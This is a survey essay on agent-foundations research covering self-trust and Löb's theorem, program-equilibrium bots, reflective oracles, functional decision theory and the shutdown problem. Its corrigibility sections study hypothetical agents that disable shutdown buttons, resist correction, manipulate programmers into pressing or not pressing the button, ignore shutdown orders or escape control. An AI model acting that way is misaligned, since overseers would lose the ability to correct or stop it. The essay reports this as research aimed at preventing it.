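- *The notebook.* An agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer that the theorem is true.

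Nik Weaver proposed that an agent that believes "I proved P", or "I proved that I proved P", should act as if P were true, without adding P to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but not the imitation problem or the original obstacle.

### A theorem prover that reasons about itself

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, of the University of Cambridge, implemented this approach in HOL4, a program that helps people write formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks every step. Their work involves two copies of HOL. HOL4 runs the outer copy, and the inner copy is a mathematical description of HOL inside the outer one.

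Kumar and others had already proved in HOL4 that every statement provable in the inner copy is true in every model of its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar still had to connect truth in a model with truth outside it. They assumed that an inaccessible cardinal exists and used it to build a particular model. They then wrote a program that takes a statement in outer HOL, constructs the inner version and proves that the two have the same meaning, working up from the smallest parts of the statement. The program is about 1,800 lines long, with about 1,000 more lines of supporting proofs.

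With these two parts, HOL4 can prove "if inner HOL proves P, then P" for almost any statement P, even a false one. For example, it can prove "if inner HOL proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", which no consistent system can prove about itself. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer copy assumes a large cardinal that the inner copy does not. Fallenstein and Kumar then extended the method to t nested cardinals to get the theorem that the operating system needs.

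Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system, leaving a working self-modifying system for later. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert noted that there was no case study, and apparently no program inside HOL that could check a proof attached to an update. Kumar led a follow-up project with money from the Future of Life Institute, but in September 2016 Soares reported slow progress because HOL itself needed more development first. He said MIRI wanted to find out whether the idea would work when implemented, and to encourage program verification specialists to build tools for self-modifying systems.

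### Christiano's objection

Although Christiano had come up with the probabilistic logic, he doubted that the obstacle mattered much for safety. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, hosted on Arbital, he considers an AI system that shares its makers' goals and estimates things as well as they do. The system would estimate how much good a proposed successor would do, just as it estimates other quantities. If it has no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate, it will value the successor about correctly, without any axiom about its own soundness.

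Christiano pointed out that people have no such axiom either. They trust themselves as far as experience shows them to be reliable. He thought an agent should treat its own judgement like the opinion of a wise colleague, as evidence that new information can override. Suppose an agent learns that it gives 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". It can then see that the sentence was true and revise the figure without paradox.

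He also considered the worry that a self-improving system needs extreme confidence in every change because small risks add up. He answered that ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, at which point the earlier work is obsolete. So the risk builds up over perhaps tens of changes, not billions. Older versions could monitor newer ones, and a human-level AI could itself do the remaining research on reliability.

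In his argument, Christiano assumed that the first system has the right goals. MIRI assumed the same in its proof-based models, so this is not a special weakness of his case. A more important gap is that he had no exact account of how an agent should learn to trust a source, including itself. He acknowledged this, but thought the problem called for very different techniques from MIRI's.

One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers agreed with Christiano, and Soares accepted most of the reviewer's comments. Soares also expected that principled reasoning with probabilities would avoid the problem, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and cited MIRI's forthcoming work on logical induction as recent progress. He thought his real disagreement with the reviewers was about how hard it would be to align a system whose reasoning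 nobody understood in a principled way, and how easily basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. He expected the alignment to be harder, and the influence easier, than they did.

This makes the Löbian obstacle look more like a test for theories of reasoning than a danger practical AI systems are likely to face. The procrastination result shows that adding probabilities is not enough by itself, but it concerns one particular logic, and Christiano was describing an agent that could revise its trust in light of evidence.

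### Later work

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to the question using agents that are not proof-based. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

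They assume, among other things, that the agent makes no error about its own best future choice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of online research notes, relaxes this assumption and finds that any such error carries over to the final result without growing. But the error must still shrink towards zero as the agent learns, or it may remain a permanent obstacle.

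Others question whether this has to come first. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling agents, thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, the commenter preferred to keep the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and let everything below it become very powerful. The operating system that never changes its proof checker relies on the same compromise.

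## How should an agent decide when others can predict it?

An agent that builds a successor has to reason about another program. Other agents may also reason about the agent itself, and if they predict its decision well, their actions will depend on that decision. Applying expected utility theory requires saying what would happen if the agent chose differently, which is hard when others can predict its choice.

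### Two copies of one program

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and a twin who reason in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets nothing | $1,000 each |

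Causal decision theory, one of the two main theories among philosophers, compares actions by their effects. The agent's action has no effect on the twin, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so a causal agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. But if the two are copies of one program with the same input, they must give the same output. Only two of the four outcomes in the table are then possible, so the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each.

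To compare those two outcomes, the agent has to suppose that its program outputs "cooperate" and work out what the twin would do. If the program outputs "defect", the supposition is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. MIRI called such a supposition a logical counterfactual. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because it treats every "if" statement with a false first half as true. An agent that has proved that it will defect can also prove "if I cooperate, I get nothing" and "if I cooperate, I get a billion dollars".

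### Cooperation by proof

One line of MIRI's research avoided this question by letting each program read the other's source code before they play. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against a copy of itself with one extra comment. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

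*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate. This is less obvious, because each copy seems to wait for the other, which suggests that both would find no proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this match, and all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

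1. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A, and PA can verify this from the code. So PA proves "if PA proves A, then B". In the same way, it proves "if PA proves B, then A".
2. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half. So PA proves "if PA proves 'A and B', then A and B".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for an agent trying to trust its successor, but it helps here. The programs' code lets PA prove the conditional in step 2, and PA can then prove, by Löb's theorem, that both programs cooperate. Mutual defection is not an equally good solution, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how their code is written, so FairBots in different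 programming languages also cooperate.

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, when it could safely defect and earn more. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the second test because it defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA could prove that it has no proof of some statement, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. Bárász and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one such program could be optimal, but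 ran into several obstacles.

### Limits on proof length

FairBot may have to search infinitely many proofs before it defects, so no computer can run it. Critch gave it a limit: it checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. To show that two copies still cooperate, he proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem:

Suppose a proof system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

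For an efficient proof system, "fast enough" means faster than the logarithm of k. The proof of cooperation is nearly the same for every k, but it has to include k itself, which takes about log k digits to write. If k is 10^100, for instance, it has only 333 binary digits. So when k is large, the proof is much shorter than the limit, and both programs find it. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each cooperates if there is a short enough proof that the other will.

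These programs always finish, but they are still impractical. The theorem gives no figure for the threshold, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k.

Critch also saw a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so a causal theorist might say one of them should print "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate. A causal theorist could reply that the choice of program does affect the opponent, who will read it, so a causal reasoner could submit FairBot. The dispute is about what a program should do after others have read it.

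Researchers are still working out what such programs do. In 2022 Critch and two colleagues left open what happens when the limited FairBot, which they renamed DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and checked the proof by computer. Their argument is short:

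1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse.
2. Their proof system treats the two words alike, so each proof has a mirror image of the same length. Swapping the words in both programs therefore reverses both programs' actions.
3. But the swap also leaves the same two programs playing each other, with their places exchanged. So the two must always take opposite actions.
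4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it must be the one that defects.

The outcomes of other matches remain unknown. For example, one program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. It cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search fails. To discover this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that the other program's search of up to k characters fails, and nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. PrudentBot could solve a similar problem with a stronger proof system, but DupocBot would need a higher limit on proof length.

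Language models offer a less exact way to read an opponent's code than formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the FairBot proof, then uses language models to interpret the code instead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested models that write programs for such games, and found that they developed ways to analyse their opponents' code and adapt to it. This makes the setting more realistic than it was in 2014, but FairBot is safe from exploitation only because it relies on proofs, and a language model can misread the code.

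### Agents that model one another

Agents that cannot read each other's code have to learn to predict each other from what they do. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of strategies that the others might be using, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities as it watches. It can be sure of learning to predict the others only if it gives their actual strategies some probability at the start. Game theorists say that the beliefs of such an agent contain a **grain of truth**. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer showed that if all players in a repeated game have such beliefs and respond optimally to them, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

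The problem is hard because the best response to a list of strategies is usually not on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy on the list is "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then always defect". The best response to any mixture of these is also on the list. But if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on it. AIXI has the same problem. It considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

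MIRI's researchers approached this question with **reflective oracles**, introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does program T output 1 with a probability above 50%?", even if T consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose T asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle calls less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle gives each answer half the time, T outputs 1 exactly half the time, and there is no contradiction. The probabilistic logic of 2013 avoided the liar paradox in a similar way, by leaving exact values uncertain.

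Leike and colleagues considered the class of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the strategies in the class. An agent can therefore consider opponents as powerful as itself.

They also covered games whose rules the agents do not know. An optimal Bayesian agent may never learn enough in such games, because it avoids any action it thinks might do permanent damage. They instead used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true, which makes it explore more. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

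This is far from a usable method. No program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, but nobody can tell when a guess is good enough.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The new paper proves that solution and strengthens several of the other results.

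Reaching a Nash equilibrium does not mean the agents cooperate. In the example with the short list, they may cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, and both are equilibria. Each player also assumes that the others choose their strategies independently, so the result gives the twins no reason to cooperate.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a rule under which the twins would cooperate. In functional decision theory, or FDT, an agent asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account everyone who computes the same function or predicts it accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agents that share a decision function to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

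The standard test is **Newcomb's problem**. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one.

A causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the box. Whatever the probability that the box is full, taking both is worth $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this, so the agent usually gets only $1,000. An FDT agent assumes that the prediction varies with its decision:

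- Taking only the opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory, the other main theory, also recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares think the theory goes wrong in other cases. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. An FDT agent smokes, because whether it has the lesion does not depend on its decision.

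In **Parfit's hitchhiker**, causal and evidential decision theory both do worse than FDT. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents would not pay once in the city, because they would see nothing to gain by it, so she usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she usually rescues it. If death is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, agents who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, and those who would not pay lose $990,000.

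To turn this into a procedure, Yudkowsky and Soares used Judea Pearl's diagrams of causes and effects. A causal agent changes its action in the diagram and updates everything the action causes. An FDT agent changes the output of its decision function, then updates its action and any predictions of that action. This requires a diagram that shows how other facts depend on a mathematical one, the function's output. FDT therefore shows where an agent needs logical counterfactuals but does not provide them, because Yudkowsky and Soares did not know how to construct such a diagram. They called this perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

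### Objections and replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, later published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). He wrote that there are no good models for supposing something impossible. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent that reasoned this way about taking both boxes could conclude that the opaque box would contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out that people reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those people do not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may already know what it will decide.

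Schwarz also rejected FDT's recommendations. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay $1. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers rarely target people they predict will refuse. Schwarz called this "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. Under FDT, the man should have children, because otherwise he would probably not exist.

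A commenter replied that nobody blackmails an FDT agent if the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, and that such blackmail is rare if the predictions are very good. Schwarz had meant the case where they are very good but imperfect. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but thought it fairer to compare theories across many problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about others, or is too proud to give in to blackmail.

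William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) offered a harsher case. The left box contains a bomb, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to choose right, and she left a note saying so. FDT recommends the left box, although the agent knows it will burn to death. For an agent choosing a policy in advance, "always take left" saves $100 almost every time and kills with a probability of 10^-24, so it is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10^26 to avoid that death. MacAskill thought this irrelevant once the agent has seen the bomb, because someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the better one.

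Abram Demski replied under the post that a decision should be judged by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. He argued that a decision problem should include a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that this method would hardly ever put an agent who takes left in front of a bomb. Another commenter noticed that the case is ambiguous. If the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb, a real agent who sees one can take right without changing the prediction, and FDT would recommend doing so.

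MacAskill's other objections are harder to answer. A predictor might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people two. She is not running anyone's decision function, so FDT would treat her forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. It is also unclear when two machines compute the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omit it wherever the ordinary one shows it. If the sign means "negative" there too, the machines compute different functions, but if it means "positive", they compute the same one. MacAskill doubted that any further fact could settle which function the foreign calculator computes. Demski answered that FDT was deliberately vague because it was an umbrella term for several theories, and that other theories face similar problems when the agent is a computer program.

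MacAskill suggested judging actions and dispositions separately. A causal theorist could then say that defecting is the right act, but that it is often better to be the sort of person who cooperates. This distinction fits MIRI's purpose fairly well, because a designer chooses how an agent will behave before it meets any predictor or blackmailer. For a designer, the bomb case is therefore a weaker objection than the missing account of logical counterfactuals. Without that account, the decision rule doesn't specify which outcomes to compare, so nobody can program an agent to use it.

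The two sides still disagreed in 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile blog post, said that no academic decision theorists accepted FDT. It argued that FDT gives no clear answer even to Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. In early July, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) described the debate as an impasse and proposed a compromise. Both sides agree that committing in advance can be useful, for example to refusing blackmail, so FDT could be treated as a theory of which commitments to make, leaving open whether keeping them is rational. An agent would still need logical counterfactuals to decide what to commit to when it faces someone similar but not identical to itself.

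## Can an agent be built to accept correction?

The people who build a very capable agent will probably make mistakes in its goals and want to correct them. But an agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to prevent the correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked whether anyone could design a powerful agent that lacks this reason.

"Corrigibility" defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. The agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too.

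Adding a penalty for deception to the agent's utility function, though an obvious approach, would not remove an incentive to mislead its programmers. An agent with that incentive would look for ways to mislead them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it was already a mistake to run a program that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the makers expect the search to fail. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

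### The shutdown problem

To make the question small enough for mathematics, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal running, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

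1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent a press;
3. does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it;
4. builds other agents only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues chose to study shutdown because it is a crude kind of correction that raises the same difficulties as other kinds, but in a simpler form. They did not expect to fit shutdown buttons to real agents.

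Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from running normally and 1 from being shut down. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and the agent can disable the button, which reduces its utility by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it.

Too large a reward for shutdown causes the opposite problem, an incentive for the agent to get itself shut down. If shutdown has a utility of 20, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 15, but an agent that can guarantee a press by giving up 1 unit of utility gets 19. If it cannot reach the button, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

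A compensation of 9 makes shutdown worth 10, the same as normal running. The agent then leaves the button alone, because that yields 10 and disabling it yields 9. But this works only while normal running is worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and normal running becomes worth 100, it expects 55 from leaving the button alone and 99 from disabling it. The compensation therefore has to change with the value the agent expects from normal running.

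### Utility indifference

Armstrong had already proposed a way to do this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to if it did not care whether the explosives went off. The 2015 paper used a variation on this idea:

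- If nobody presses the button: U = U_N
- If someone presses it: U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the utility function for normal operation, U_S is the one for shutdown, and a is the agent's first action. E[U_N | no press, a] is the value of U_N the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. In the example, f = 10 − 1 = 9.

After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press, a] + f(a). The two shutdown terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press, a], which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The chance of a press therefore doesn't affect its expected utility. It chooses whichever first action would be best if nobody were going to press the button, and it won't give up even a little expected utility to make a press more or less likely. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down, because its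 first action has already fixed the compensation f(a) and it can gain more only by increasing U_S.

Soares and colleagues rejected this solution for two reasons. One is that the agent will not give up any expected utility to keep the button working or to build it into successors. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery. If it includes code that stops the machinery safely after a press, normal running is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1. Leaving the code out saves a little time, so normal running is worth 10.01, but a press then leaves the machinery running, which scores −1,000 under U_S. The compensation is 9 with the code and 1,010.01 without it. Because the compensation offsets the loss from a press, however large, the agent expects 10 with the code and 10.01 without it, so it leaves the code out.

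The researchers thought it would be hard to make an agent maintain its own shutdown button. An agent that behaves exactly as it would without a button cannot also put effort into maintaining one. An agent told to preserve the button above all else might waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

Their other objection was that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so by the formula the agent expects 10, and it builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but on tails the agent now shuts down and receives as much as it would have for heads.

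An agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange to shut down whenever they fail. If it could not press the button itself, it could commit to doing damage after every failure so that the programmers would press it. It would also have a reason to stop them from pressing the button after what it considers good news. So it breaks the second and third conditions after all. Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of them would be. They thought a different treatment of counterfactuals might help, but did not work one out.

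Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with successors, but its agents still act on false beliefs and accept bad bets. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through putting up a building. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building apart could keep the agent running for days. The paper left the problem "wide-open".

### Interruptions and off-switches

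The problem takes another form in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying in boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the boxes outside more important.

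Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and looked for agents that learn as if nobody will interrupt them again. Q-learning, a common algorithm, already does this. After each step it updates its estimates using the best action available next, whether or not it takes that action. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action it does take, so interruptions bias its estimates. A small change corrects this. These results hold in the long run, if the interruptions leave the agent enough chance to explore.

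MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was correct, whereas the 2015 paper was about agents whose goals might be wrong. An agent that expects no more interruptions also has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong noted that a robot scheduled to shut down at 2 a.m. every night should prepare for it, and that this case might need a completely different solution.

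In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Stuart Russell, wanted to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or show the human the plan and let her decide. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case is true, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

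The robot defers because her decision gives it information about its own goal. If she might decide wrongly, deferring is worth less, and once she errs more than 40% of the time in this example, the robot should go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that ignoring a human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. But a robot that is certain about its goal will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the human and the machine each know something the other does not, and finds that giving either of them more information can make the machine defer either more or less.

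Ryan Carey, whom MIRI had hired in 2016, examined what happens if the robot's uncertainty is badly designed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. The human knows which value is right, and the robot can learn about it from her instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign for a minus, in which case the robot treats the risky plan as worth either 2 or 54. No instruction can then make the safe plan look better, so the robot always chooses the risky one and ignores any order to shut down. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can gain on average from all the other cases.

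If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can ask for the safe plan and switch off any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average. But if it finds a way, a faulty robot will avoid situations where she can give the order. In a simple version of utility indifference, compensation prevents this if avoiding them leaves the robot worse off, but not if it brings even a slight gain.

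Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module that people could verify separately. It should work despite serious errors elsewhere, and the rest of the system should have no reason to remove it. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game shows that uncertainty can give an agent a good reason to defer, but only about the things its designers made it uncertain about, and a shutdown button matters most when they have left something out.

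### Thornley's theorems

The 2015 paper dealt with agents that maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for more general features that make an agent hard to shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems, each under conditions that look harmless:

- An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it.
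- An agent with many preferences about its work will usually have preferences about shutdown as well.
- An agent with even a little patience will sometimes give up something now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

For the second theorem, Thornley imagines an agent that can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either. This gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It must then prefer a long life with three facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with only one. So it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence the button.

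These theorems rule out guaranteed shutdown only for agents that meet all the conditions. One condition of the first theorem is that the agent does not mind tampering with the button as such. Designers could try to train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubted they could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. A more promising condition to drop was completeness, which the other two theorems require. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, the smallest improvement to either option settles the choice.

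In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed giving agents incomplete preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Similarly, Thornley's agent picks the better of two lives of the same length, but chooses at random between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

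Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of each length when it compares plans. Suppose that in the earlier example, disabling the button usually works but sometimes fails. Leaving it alone is worth 10 in a long life and 1 in a short one. Disabling it lowers each value by 1, to 9 and 0. The agent leaves the button alone, because the only advantage of disabling it is a higher chance of a long life, which the agent ignores. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, so the designers do not need to get its goals right first. Thornley's proposal covers only shutdown, not other parts of corrigibility such as repairing safety measures and building obedient successors.

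Designers can train this pattern by hiding an agent's earlier choices from it and giving it less reward when it keeps choosing the same run length. Its best policy is then to choose a length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks to collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. In new grids, the agents varied the length of their runs and collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. By this measure they did 11% to 18% better than agents with ordinary training. A language model performed almost perfectly, but it only had to answer multiple-choice questions about similar grids.

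This measure doesn't count the coins the agent gives up by choosing shorter runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, pointed out that the agent chooses a short run half the time even if a longer run would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues agree that the expected number of coins is a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown.

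Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that a dangerous agent would be hard to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting off the ground and still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, since the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, and Carey's objection applies to both, because an agent with the wrong goals may not treat the request as a reason to stop. Thorstad answers that an agent with imperfect goals can still care enough about people to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is plausible, but it assumes that training will produce such an agent, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training goes wrong.

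### Other designs

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's goal. Its operators shut it down in return for useful work. If it escapes their control, it shuts itself down, which also alerts them that it has become capable of escaping. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this risk less serious.

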